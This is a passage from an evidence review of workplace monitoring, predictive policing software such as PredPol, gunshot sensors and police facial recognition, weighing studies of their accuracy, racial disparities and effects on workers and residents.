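The difference in speed is the most striking. Anxiety was common even among people whose employers did not track them, so monitoring can explain only part of it. Only 7 per cent of all workers, roughly 90 people, had been injured, so the injury comparisons are less precise than they look.

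Employers may also monitor dangerous jobs more. Hertel-Fernandez therefore adjusted for occupation, industry, employer size, union presence and workers' own characteristics. The adjusted injury rates were 9.6 per cent for workers tracked all the time and 5.2 per cent for those never tracked. Categories such as "warehousing" still include some jobs that are much riskier than others, and he says the survey cannot settle whether monitoring causes injuries. The results are at least consistent with workers hurrying to meet monitored targets.

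The effects of monitoring differed greatly depending on why workers thought their employer used it. Forty-two per cent of workers agreed that their employer used monitoring to protect health and safety, 31 per cent that it did so to discipline people, and 18 per cent that it did so to discourage them from speaking up about problems. Hertel-Fernandez found no link between monitoring and unsafe speed or injury where workers saw it as a way to protect them or improve their work, but a strong link where they saw it as punitive. Among those who strongly agreed that their employer monitored them for discipline, 57 per cent said they had to work too fast, compared with 14 per cent of those who strongly disagreed.

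This is some of the best evidence for separating tracking from punishment, because the employer's purpose should matter less if all tracking of workers' movements were equally harmful. But the same people reported both the purpose and the harm, and workers who are exhausted and angry may assume the worst about why their manager uses cameras. A stronger study would compare workplaces that use identical equipment under different disciplinary rules, and would take injury data from medical records.

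### Monitoring as imprisonment

Jansen and three colleagues found in a Dutch survey that workers monitored by devices felt less recognised, and they make an unusually direct comparison with prison. They use a definition of imprisonment from one of the team, the legal philosopher Hadassa Noorda, that does not require a cell. Under this definition, imprisonment restricts people's physical liberty and takes away control over how their lives are organised, including their daily rhythm, property and work.

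Their main example is Teleperformance, one of the world's largest call-centre companies. The company used webcams in some employees' homes to detect breaches of the rules, which included eating during a shift. If a worker left her desk, used her phone or stopped typing, the system photographed her and sent the picture to her manager. Workers under these rules have little say over when they stand up or eat.

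The survey covered less extreme monitoring. It asked employees whether anyone or anything monitored four aspects of their work: presence, activity or hours, performance, and whether they followed procedures. The examples of devices included an ordinary time clock. Employees reported that devices monitored an average of about 0.5 of the four aspects, while supervisors monitored nearly two.

The effects were small. Each additional aspect monitored by a device was associated with a rise of 0.047 in feeling unrecognised at work, on a scale from 1 to 5. Employees with all four aspects monitored would therefore score about 0.19 higher than those with none, which is a fifth of the typical variation between employees. Employees from non-Western migrant backgrounds scored 0.33 higher than other Dutch employees who were alike in monitoring, education, occupation and the other factors measured, so their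 feeling of being unrecognised came mostly from something other than the devices.

Workers whom devices monitored more heavily were also slightly more likely to feel excluded or looked down on by society, even after the researchers accounted for how they felt at work. If this finding holds up, it is important because most research on monitoring looks only at its effects at work.

The survey does not establish that monitoring feels like prison. It did not directly measure autonomy, the link on which the theory depends, and the answers date from 2018 to 2020, before the pandemic spread monitoring into people's homes. Calling a time clock imprisonment would also make it harder to describe what Teleperformance did. The comparison is more useful for rules that stop people from moving, eating or going to the toilet, and a labour inspector could look for such rules.

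### What 122 studies add

In September 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates questions for Congress, published *Digital Surveillance*, a review of research on monitoring at work. It covers the 122 studies that GAO found relevant and sound enough, out of 249 from 2020 to 2024. GAO also interviewed eleven organisations, including unions' researchers, civil liberties advocates and security industry trade associations.

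The studies of physical health seem to favour monitoring. Of 36 studies, 13 found that devices could warn workers of health or safety problems, 13 found that they could reduce the risk of injury, and only four found that monitoring increased that risk. The results on mental health were less favourable. Of 38 studies, two found that workers felt safer, eight found harm from constant surveillance, and six found harm when employers did not explain what they were doing.

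These counts can mislead. Seven studies appear in both favourable lists of 13, and two of the four unfavourable studies also appear among those that found a lower risk of injury. Many of the favourable studies tested whether a sensor could detect conditions such as fatigue in construction workers or sleepiness in drivers. The unfavourable studies more often examined what happened to people at work, including delivery workers in New York. Even a wristband that detects exhaustion perfectly may not help a worker whose manager will not let her rest.

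The two sets of findings are compatible because a sensor can prevent an accident when someone uses it to stop dangerous work, while a productivity target can cause one by making people rush. GAO concluded that the effects depend on how employers use the tools. It also warned that many studies relied on workers' own reports, few used clinical measures of health, and few followed people over time.

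The interviews included another example of how an accurate record could mislead a manager. If a hotel housekeeper cannot finish a room because there are no clean towels, software that records only how long the room took would make the housekeeper look slow.

The review shows that researchers know little about how monitoring affects workers of different races. Seven of the eleven organisations thought that monitoring could damage the job prospects of workers of some races or ethnicities, but only two of the 122 studies found that tools might misjudge Black workers' performance. Those two studies, which shared two authors, examined software that is supposed to read emotions, not exception reports, scan rates or GPS check-ins. Complaints to federal agencies about discrimination, safety and union rights could have provided some of the missing evidence, but officials told the office that the agencies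 do not record which claims involve digital surveillance.

### The case for workplace data

*How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience* (Clemens, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, defends these tools against critics by arguing that collecting data is not the same as surveillance. It reserves the word "surveillance" for observation that expresses distrust, such as watching what people eat at lunch. Under that definition, a sensor that collects data to warn a worker when her sleeve is near a moving belt is not surveillance.

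He therefore argues that lawmakers should regulate how employers use data, not the technology itself. He wants them to encourage devices that prevent injuries and to concentrate restrictions on high-risk uses such as disciplinary decisions. The American survey supports him on an important point, since protective monitoring was not linked to unsafe speed or injury. Critics who treat every workplace sensor as carceral would have trouble explaining that result.

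Some of Clemens's evidence is less relevant than it seems. In one trial, grocery workers who wore back-support suits got through 8 per cent more work and reported 30 per cent less back pain. But a suit can support a worker's back without sending her employer a record of how often she bends. Clemens complains that officials class braking systems with cameras as surveillance. Crediting workplace data with the benefits of a back support similarly confuses safety equipment with monitoring.

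He also says that American companies are barely adopting the new tools, citing a government survey in which about 4 per cent of firms used them in 2021. This is compatible with 68 per cent of workers reporting monitoring, because the government survey counted firms, most of which are small, and covered only robots, advanced sensors and similar equipment. A supermarket chain with a camera over every till could fall outside the 4 per cent.

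The harder problem for his principle is that an employer can change how it uses the data after installing the equipment. A badge that shows who is still inside during a fire can also show who took a long break. Seven of the organisations GAO interviewed worried about this kind of misuse. The security industry's trade associations said that most monitoring tools were designed for safety and security and could be poor measures of productivity. Some designs avoid the problem, such as a wearable that warns only its wearer and deletes the reading, so a manager has no data to use against the worker. A promise in the staff handbook gives weaker protection because the employer can rewrite it.

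Clemens agrees that consistent measures leave less room for managers' prejudice, and adds that workers who can see the measures would know how employers judge them. Two studies that Cavounidis and colleagues discuss give this some support. When a retailer introduced a test for job applicants, Black and white recruits both stayed longer, and minority hiring did not noticeably change. Drug testing raised Black employment, perhaps because employers without test results had suspected Black applicants of using drugs. Both studies concern tests rather than continuous monitoring, and Cavounidis and colleagues warn that information that helps one worker can still hurt the prospects of others in her group.

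Some of the people who report the most monitoring may also see advantages in it. The Pew Research Center found that majorities of Black, Hispanic, white and Asian adults in the United States opposed employers' use of AI to track workers' movements, but opposition was lower among Black adults (58 per cent) and Hispanic adults (54 per cent) than among white adults (63 per cent) and Asian adults (71 per cent). The lower opposition among Black and Hispanic adults might reflect distrust of human managers or familiarity with tracking.

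Clemens relies partly on the market to limit ordinary productivity tracking. He says most employers avoid overusing tools such as keystroke counters because heavy use damages morale and drives staff away. This does little to protect workers who cannot easily quit. Employers also cannot assume that the tracking pays for itself, since Jansen's team describes the evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance as "mixed at best", despite good results from the restaurants that adopted till monitoring.

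Although Clemens complains about the critics' language, he concedes that false positives and unreliable data are still widespread, citing a lorry driver who loses points on his safety score for braking hard to avoid a deer. Until systems can account for such circumstances, he says, workers should have a clear way to challenge what the software flags, especially when their job or pay is at stake. The honest cashier on the service desk and the aide with a bad phone signal also need such a process.

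## Predictive policing and gunshot sensors

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Police then patrol those places or monitor those people. The best-documented product is PredPol, which academics at the University of California, Los Angeles developed and released in 2011. Its founders published the formula, and journalists later found millions of its forecasts on an unprotected server.

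PredPol made an unusually strong claim of neutrality. The company said that because its software had no data on race, it "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" seen with other methods. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, quoted the claim in its study of PredPol's forecasts.

### From crime reports to patrol boxes

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes how the system worked in Los Angeles. Police computers sent the type, time and address of each newly reported crime to the company's servers. The software divided each police district into squares 150 metres wide, about the size of a city block. At four every morning it scored every square using the past 365 days of reports. The 20 highest-scoring squares appeared as boxes on a map, which officers collected at the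 start of their shift.

The score is the expected rate of crime in a square:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in square n at time t. The background rate, μₙ, reflects how much crime the square usually has. The sum adds a term for each earlier crime in the square, at time tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the effect fades. Mathematicians call such a process self-exciting, because each event makes another more likely for a while. Seismologists use the same kind of formula for earthquake aftershocks.

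Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. Square A has a background rate of 0.025, or about nine crimes a year, but has had none recently. Square B has a background rate of only 0.01, but someone burgled a house there yesterday. The burglary adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.018, so B's score is 0.028 and it ranks above A. Three days after the burglary, B's score has dropped to just under 0.025, and A ranks higher. Even a score of 0.028 predicts only about one crime every 36 days.

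In practice the map changed slowly. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 62 per cent of the boxes the software drew were still on the map 30 days later, compared with 3 per cent of those a human analyst drew. Someone living in one of the software's boxes could therefore see extra patrols for months.

There is a good case for concentrating patrols. One study cited by The Markup found that half of Seattle's reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5 per cent of its blocks. Mohler and colleagues describe an experiment in Philadelphia in which areas with intensive foot patrols had 23 per cent fewer crimes than similar areas without them. People who live on high-crime blocks are often the victims, and may want more police.

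### Lists of people

Some police departments have forecast who will be involved in crime instead of where it will happen. In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, to warn him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police, but he was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list". The statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac recount the case in *To predict and serve?* (2016).

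Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked people by their risk of being involved in gun violence, as perpetrators or victims. Combining the two makes the score hard to act on, because someone likely to be shot needs protection, which a warning to behave may not provide. The Chicago Sun-Times obtained the database in 2017 and reported that Black men made up 85 per cent of the people with the highest scores. To tell whether the scores exaggerated their risk, a researcher would also need to know what share of the people involved in shootings were Black men. A fair test of the list would compare people on it with similar people who were not.

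In Pasco County, Florida, sheriff's deputies checked on people on a similar list more than 12,500 times, according to a Tampa Bay Times investigation that The Markup summarises. At least one in ten were children, many of whom had only one or two previous arrests.

Lists like these fit the definition of carceral logic more closely than patrol boxes do. A box exposes everyone inside it to extra policing, but only until they leave, whereas a person on a list remains a suspect wherever he goes and may not know that the list exists.

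### How patrols can confirm a forecast

Police records include crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover on patrol. Only the second kind depends directly on where officers go. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will discover more of its crime, and software trained on those discoveries will send them back there.

Lum and Isaac tested this with drug crime in Oakland, California. They used a national health survey and census data to estimate where drug users lived, and found them spread fairly evenly across the city. Yet two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of Oakland. They also ran PredPol's published formula on the police records for 2011. Its predictions would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was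 similar.

They then assumed that officers would discover 20 per cent more crime wherever the software sent them, and fed those extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the places the software had already chosen. The first result shows the formula reproducing a distorted record, while the second shows a feedback loop based on an assumed 20 per cent increase that they did not observe in Oakland.

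PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected that the company did not forecast drug crime. He told Mic that drug laws "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods", much the same concern that Lum and Isaac had raised. Lum, who worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, explains in the group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offered a way to check the police records.

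The company's practice was also less consistent than MacDonald suggested. In correspondence with San Francisco police in 2012 and 2013, a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the crimes the software predicted (quoted in Isaac 2018, *Human in the Loop*). The Markup later found nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions for Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald replied that the company advised against such uses but that police departments made their own decisions.

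*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in one neighbourhood and black balls for recorded crimes in another. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood it stands for. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

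If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime, the balls in the urn may never reach an equal split. When the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, the long-run share of red depends on chance but averages 60 per cent over many repetitions, so the initial imbalance never corrects itself. Even a slight difference in crime makes the result worse. If the chance of discovering a crime is 10 per cent in one neighbourhood and 11 per cent in the other, the officer eventually spends practically all the time in the second.

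That can take a long time when the urn keeps every ball. The effect appears sooner in a simpler example, in which a department divides each month's patrols according to the previous month's records alone. The department sends out 1,000 patrols a month, starting with 500 in each of two neighbourhoods. In the first month, they discover 50 crimes in neighbourhood A and 55 in B. B has 52.4 per cent of the recorded crime, so it gets 524 patrols in the second month. These discover about 58 crimes, while the remaining 476 discover about 48 in A, and B's share rises again.

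The last column of the table adds the crimes that residents report each month, 100 in A and 110 in B, regardless of where police patrol.

| Month | Patrols sent to B, using discoveries only | Patrols sent to B, using discoveries and residents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 53.2% |
| 11 | 72.2% | 53.6% |
| 26 | 91.6% | 53.6% |
| 51 | 99.2% | 53.6% |

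The correct share is 52.4 per cent, so residents' reports almost eliminate the problem. Ensign and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. This is a good defence of PredPol's usual product, which mostly forecast burglary and car crime, because victims report many of those crimes themselves. Drug possession rarely has a victim who calls the police.

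But the example assumes that residents of both neighbourhoods are equally willing to call. If people in B reported crime twice as readily, police would receive 220 reports there instead of 110, and would eventually send B about 69 per cent of patrols. The direction of this error is hard to predict. Isaac cites a study of American crime surveys from 1973 to 2005 in which non-white victims were much less likely than white victims to report crimes. The Markup, drawing on a 2019 federal report, says white victims were less likely to report than Black or Hispanic ones. Trust in the police can also change suddenly. Isaac describes research estimating that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude.

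Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction for crimes that police discover. The more likely police were to patrol a neighbourhood, the smaller the share of these crimes the software should count there. If 90 patrols discover nine crimes in one place and ten patrols discover one in another, the software keeps each of the nine with a 10 per cent probability and the single crime with a 90 per cent probability. Both places then contribute 0.9 crimes on average, so the software correctly treats them as equal. In simulations with PredPol's formula, the corrected forecasts were close to the true crime rates, though still noisy.

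To use the correction, a police department has to know which crimes its officers discovered. The reports that Plainfield, New Jersey, gave The Markup did not show whether an officer or a member of the public had reported each crime.

### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues tested the software against police analysts, a more useful comparison than random patrols. In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, the software and an analyst each drew 20 boxes on a map for every shift. Officers received one of the two maps at random each day and did not know that there were two kinds. The trial ran for 510 division-days between November 2011 and January 2013.

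In one Los Angeles division and two areas of Kent, England, the researchers also compared forecasts on days when officers did not patrol the boxes, since a patrol might prevent a predicted crime.

| Area | Share of land in the boxes | Crimes inside the software's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Los Angeles | 1.32% | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.11% | 9.8% | 6.8% |
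| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.12% | 6.8% | 4.0% |

The software clearly forecast recorded crime better than the analysts did, but it still missed over 90 per cent of the crimes. It also saved the analysts at least an hour and a half of drawing boxes each day.

The evidence that the software reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues estimated that an average amount of patrolling in the software's boxes cut crime by 7.4 per cent, or 4.3 crimes per division per week. The estimate for the analysts' boxes was about half that and could have been due to chance. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a university guide to policing research, rates the trial "Very Rigorous" and the method effective.

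But a significant result for one method and a non-significant result for the other do not establish that the first works better. The estimates were about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol for the software and about half a crime fewer for the analysts. That difference is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. In a later paper on the same trial, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler concede that the results were too imprecise to show that the software cut crime more than the analysts did. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide, nevertheless describes the difference as statistically significant.

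The raw figures also show little difference between the methods. In the Foothill division, where each method was used on 62 days, the paper reports 346 crimes on the software's days and 347 on the analyst's.

The 7.4 per cent figure could also overstate how effective the patrols were. The map officers used was chosen at random, but the time they spent in the boxes depended on how much they had to spare. On days with little crime, officers answer fewer calls and can spend longer in the boxes. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol and three others sat on its advisory board, as the paper discloses, so an independent replication would be particularly valuable.

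Brantingham and colleagues checked the trial's arrest records for racial bias. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested were similar on days when the software drew the boxes and days when analysts did. Roughly twice as many arrests took place inside the software's boxes as inside the analysts', but recorded crime was also about twice as high there, and the number of arrests per crime was the same or lower.

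This is useful evidence that replacing the analysts did not make arrests more unequal, at least for a system built on reports of burglary and car crime. It does not establish that the arrests were fair. If analysts were already sending patrols disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods, software that did the same would pass the test. The paper acknowledges this, and also that it did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

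### Who lives in the boxes

The Markup analysed 5.9 million forecasts that PredPol made between 2018 and 2021 for 38 American cities and counties. In 32 of these places, the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the city or county as a whole. The most targeted neighbourhoods had a higher-than-average proportion of white residents in only eight places. In Jacksonville, Texas, the software forecast 3,276 assaults at one public housing complex over 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, only four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said that the department had set up too many shifts and that this produced repeat forecasts.

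These figures don't show whether the boxes were in the wrong place. MacDonald replied that the software had no information about who lived in a neighbourhood, and that neighbourhoods with more boxes were those where residents reported more crime. The Markup could not test that because it had no independent measure of crime. It also had little information on whether officers went to the boxes. In the 11 departments that provided arrest data, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same on days with and without a forecast, so the software may have had little effect on what police did.

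A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders calculated that, if Indianapolis had used the software, Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The study also found a way to reduce the gap, though it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. MacDonald told The Markup that the company had not adopted it because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". His argument is serious if patrols prevent burglaries, but much weaker if they mainly lead to searches of people walking home.

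### Accuracy in Plainfield, and what officers did with the maps

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared forecasts for Plainfield with crime reports from February to December 2018. It excluded the few forecast areas that officers had visited. Of 5,722 forecasts of robbery or serious assault, 32 (0.6 per cent) matched a reported crime. For burglary, the rate was 0.1 per cent.

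Those rates are low partly because there were so many boxes. Police recorded only 139 robberies and serious assaults in the period, so even if a different forecast had matched each one, the success rate would have been about 2.4 per cent. The share of crimes that the software correctly forecast is more informative. Only 20 of the 139 happened where and when it had forecast one. Across all the types of crime it covered, it correctly forecast 34 of 336, about 10 per cent, which The Markup judged slightly better than throwing darts at a map. One city cannot represent the 38, and both the forecasts and the test relied on crimes that people had reported.

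Plainfield's officers hardly used the forecasts. Patrols turned up in a box in 129 of 23,760 cases, which officials said was a coincidence. In Los Angeles, the police inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most locations but sometimes stayed for over an hour. Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that officers there often questioned the forecasts, and that many thought they already knew much the same thing from experience. Elgin later dropped the software.

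The software also monitored officers. PredPol kept "dosage" data on when they entered each box and how long they stayed, which could help a department find out whether patrols worked. But a supervisor could also use the data to identify officers who avoided the boxes, just as a warehouse manager can use scan rates to identify slow workers. In the Los Angeles trial, officers logged their own arrivals and departures on computers in their cars. Mohler and colleagues suggested using satellite tracking in future, which would also track officers the rest of the time. But officers on patrol have more discretion than most monitored workers. Those in the Los Angeles trial could choose what to do once they reached a box, so identical maps could lead to a friendly conversation or a search.

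PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to SoundThinking's own similar product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the code for Geolitica's forecasting model. The Plainfield results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate SoundThinking's product is.

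### What a gunshot sensor adds to the record

A gunshot detection system detects loud bangs through microphones placed around a neighbourhood. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if a bang reaches one microphone a second before another, its source is about 340 metres closer to the first. Several microphones can narrow down the location. Software, sometimes with a human reviewer, then has to distinguish gunfire from fireworks, construction noise or a backfiring car before police receive an alert.

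The main argument for the sensors is that many people who hear a shot do not call the police. An alert could bring help to a wounded person in an empty street. Unlike ordinary crime records, it also doesn't depend on whether residents trust the police or whether an officer is nearby.

It does depend on where a city puts the microphones. Suppose two districts each have 100 shootings a year, and residents report 20 in each. If the city installs sensors in only one district and they raise the number recorded there to 80, that district will appear to have four times as much gunfire as the other, even if the sensors work perfectly. A city that used these records to decide where to send patrols or put more sensors would repeat the mistake in the urn example. The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose would have to account for where the microphones are as well as where police patrol.

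Police can also record an alert itself as a crime report. In Plainfield, ShotSpotter alerts went into a category called "offenses not covered by other classes", together with public drinking, illegal dumping and kidnapping. A count of reports in that category would therefore mix sensor alerts with people's complaints.

Alerts are difficult to check afterwards. Suppose police respond to 100 alerts and find a victim, a witness or a spent cartridge at ten of them. The other 90 may include fireworks and real shots fired by someone who drove away, so counting them all as false positives or all as gunfire would misstate the error rate. Testers can estimate it better by firing blanks and setting off fireworks at known places and times, although a controlled test will not include every noise in a busy street.

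Accuracy is only part of what a city needs to know. Faster arrivals matter if more gunshot victims survive or police solve more shootings, so a good evaluation would compare those outcomes in similar districts before and after the sensors went in. It would also count the people officers stopped while responding to alerts. An alert leads officers to expect someone with a gun but doesn't identify that person, so they may suspect whoever is still in the street.

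### Forecasting in British police forces

In its 2025 report *Automated Racism*, Amnesty International UK found that at least 33 British police forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used predictive tools. Thirty-two had used them to make forecasts about places and 11 about individuals. Amnesty says there is no good evidence that the tools keep people safe, and wants the government to ban them.

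Amnesty's examples of individual profiling are the most troubling. London's Violence Harm Assessment lets police profile people based on intelligence reports, even if they have never committed a crime. Essex's model of knife crime and violence used data about people's criminal associates, mental health and drug use. Hope Chilokoa-Mullen of the 4Front Project, a youth organisation, said police had told some of its members they were being stopped because they were "on a database", but not which one. Without knowing which database, they would have little chance of getting a mistake corrected.

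The evidence on place-based forecasts is mixed. Amnesty says the West Midlands system for predicting knife crime and serious violence was wrong eight times out of ten. Judging whether the system did better than an experienced officer's guess would also require knowing how large the areas were and how long a period each forecast covered. Amnesty also found no conclusive evidence that mapping in Essex had reduced crime.

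Amnesty relies heavily on stop-and-search figures to show racial harm. In the West Midlands in 2024, police stopped Black people at about four and a half times the rate of white people (10.3 versus 2.3 per 1,000). In Lambeth, south London, police began using forecasts to target the north of the borough in September 2020. Between December 2020 and October 2021, they stopped Black people in Lambeth more than four times as often as white people. Eighty per cent of the stops there led to no further action.

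These are large disparities, but the forecasts may not have caused them. Amnesty's national figures for the year to March 2023 are 24.5 stops per 1,000 Black people and 5.9 per 1,000 white people, a ratio of just over four to one. The ratio in Essex was almost three to one. The forces Amnesty criticises do not stand out clearly from the national pattern, although so many forces use these tools that the national figures are a poor comparison. The chair of the National Police Chiefs' Council has said that British policing is institutionally racist. This makes it more likely that the records behind the forecasts are skewed, but it does not establish how much the software adds to the disparities. Forces could help to answer that by publishing the dates and locations of their forecasts, so that researchers could compare stops in the same streets before, during and after their use.

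## Facial recognition by police, shops and employers

Facial recognition software points police to a particular person, whereas a patrol box or a gunshot alert sends them to a place and leaves them to decide whom to suspect there. Police use facial recognition to identify people in security footage, shops use it to spot people they have accused of stealing, and some employers use it to check who is logging in to work.

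### How a face search works

Developers train the software on huge collections of photographs, adjusting it to give higher similarity scores to pairs of pictures that show the same person and lower scores to pairs that show different people. The trained software can turn any face into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar faces.

Unlocking a phone by face takes one comparison, with the owner's stored face, while a police search takes many. The software converts a picture of the unknown person, called the probe, into numbers and typically compares them with the numbers for every photograph in a gallery, which may contain mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures copied from the internet. It then sorts the gallery by similarity score and shows the officer either the faces that score above a set threshold or a fixed number of the closest ones.

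NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency to its tests of face-matching software, explains that police searches have traditionally returned a fixed number of candidates. If the person in the photograph police submit is not in the database, a list of eight candidates contains eight wrong people, however good the software is. The guide also warns that a similarity score is not a probability. Developers choose their own scales, so a "93% match" does not mean a 93 per cent chance that two photographs show the same person.

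Raising the threshold produces fewer wrong candidates but misses more of the right ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts a dispute over this setting. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software at its default threshold of 80 per cent. The software matched 28 of the members, disproportionately people of colour, to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that police should use 99 per cent, and that the ACLU's gallery might have contained too many people of colour. Both points are reasonable, but they imply that an officer who leaves the default in place can get bad results, and that the choice of gallery can create a racial disparity.

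### Small error rates and large galleries

The false match rate is the chance that the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people. If the rate is f and the gallery holds N photographs, a search for someone who is not in it returns N × f wrong faces on average. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^N

The table uses a false match rate of one in 100,000.

| Photographs in the gallery | Average number of wrong faces | Chance of at least one |
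|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

The formula treats each comparison as independent, which is not true of every product. The best software also does much better than this. In a NIST test that searched for mugshots in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, the leading product wrongly identified someone in about one search in 300. But a frame from a shop's ceiling camera is much harder to match than a mugshot.

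A group's false match rate can matter more than its share of the gallery. NIST gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, where the false match rate is one in 100,000 for women and one in 10 million for men. Out of 1,000 searches for women who are not in the gallery, about 180 would return a wrong face, compared with eight out of 1,000 for men.

When police search a gallery of arrest photographs, the risk of a false match depends partly on whom they have arrested in the past. Suppose two groups offend at the same rate, but police have arrested and photographed 20,000 people in one group and 5,000 in the other. The software has a false match rate of one in a million within each group and never confuses members of different groups. If an offender is not in the gallery, a search has a 2 per cent chance of returning an innocent person when the offender belongs to the heavily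 policed group, and a 0.5 per cent chance when the offender belongs to the other. If the software is also ten times as likely to confuse members of the heavily policed group, the 2 per cent chance rises to about 18 per cent.

A gallery of driving licence photographs would reduce this skew, but it would expose millions more people to false matches. Photographs and records can also be hard to remove. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes an innocent man in Jacksonville whose police report still existed after a judge ordered the case expunged.

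Live cameras usually search a much smaller gallery, a watchlist, but they search it for everyone who walks past. If 50,000 people, ten of them on the watchlist, pass a camera and the software raises a false alarm for one person in 1,000, officers will receive about 50 false alerts and at most ten correct ones. British police are expanding this kind of use. *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026), from Crow's Nest's newsletter on surveillance, reported in November that Merseyside Police would use live cameras in Liverpool and that London's Metropolitan Police had begun a trial in which 100 officers search faces by phone.

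### Error by race since 2018

*Gender Shades* (2018) made unequal error rates widely known. It tested software that classifies faces as male or female, not software that matches faces, and found far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Microsoft then balanced its training photographs and quickly improved its results for Black women.

In 2019, NIST tested facial recognition algorithms on more than 18 million images and found that most had different error rates for different demographic groups. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, notes in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that one algorithm falsely matched Black women ten times as often as white men, but still only 0.1 per cent of the time. That rate may be low enough for unlocking a phone, but in a gallery containing 100,000 Black women it would produce about 100 false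 matches per search. Police would have to set a stricter threshold, and would then miss more of the people they were looking for.

Software has become much more accurate since then, but large gaps between demographic groups remain. A Federation of American Scientists analysis of NIST's results from March 2025 found that, among the ten best-performing algorithms, the average false match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. The top algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about one in 50 among West African women over 65.

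These tests used good, front-facing photographs, so bad cameras cannot explain the results. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* suggests that false matches can vary between groups because developers trained an algorithm on too few people from some of them. Algorithms from East Asia have tended to do better on East Asian faces, and Western ones on white faces, which supports this explanation. But some researchers have balanced their training data and still found unequal errors.

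NIST's guide of December 2025 covers gallery searches, which are closer to what police do. One algorithm raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which accounts for only a small part of the gap. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so a police force can avoid much of the disparity by choosing its software carefully.

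The exact ratios are uncertain because NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, the smallest groups provide less data, and some countries may have more mislabelled photographs. The chief scientist of a leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice the racial gap is a factor of about 1.5. A gap of that size would still matter in a large gallery.

In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's test results for the software that police use to search custody photographs. At some settings, the software wrongly included Black and Asian people in its results more often than white people.

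### The known wrongful arrests

Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, name 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false match. Police also wrongly arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio and Jalil Richardson, who are not on that list, bringing the total to at least 16. Counts vary with the cases each organisation has confirmed, and the Federation of American Scientists had documented nine by March 2026.

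In 2024 the ACLU knew of seven cases, and nearly all the people arrested were Black. Most people in the known cases are still Black, but at least three of the 14 on the later list, Kimberlee Williams, Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon, are white. An exact breakdown is not possible because the sources do not give everyone's race.

| Person arrested | Why police should have doubted the match | Time in custody |
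|---|---|---|
| Christopher Gatlin | The photograph was grainy and showed a hooded, partly hidden face | 17 months |
| Porcha Woodruff | She was eight months pregnant and the suspect was not | 11 hours |
| Kimberlee Williams | She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, where the crimes took place | 6 months |
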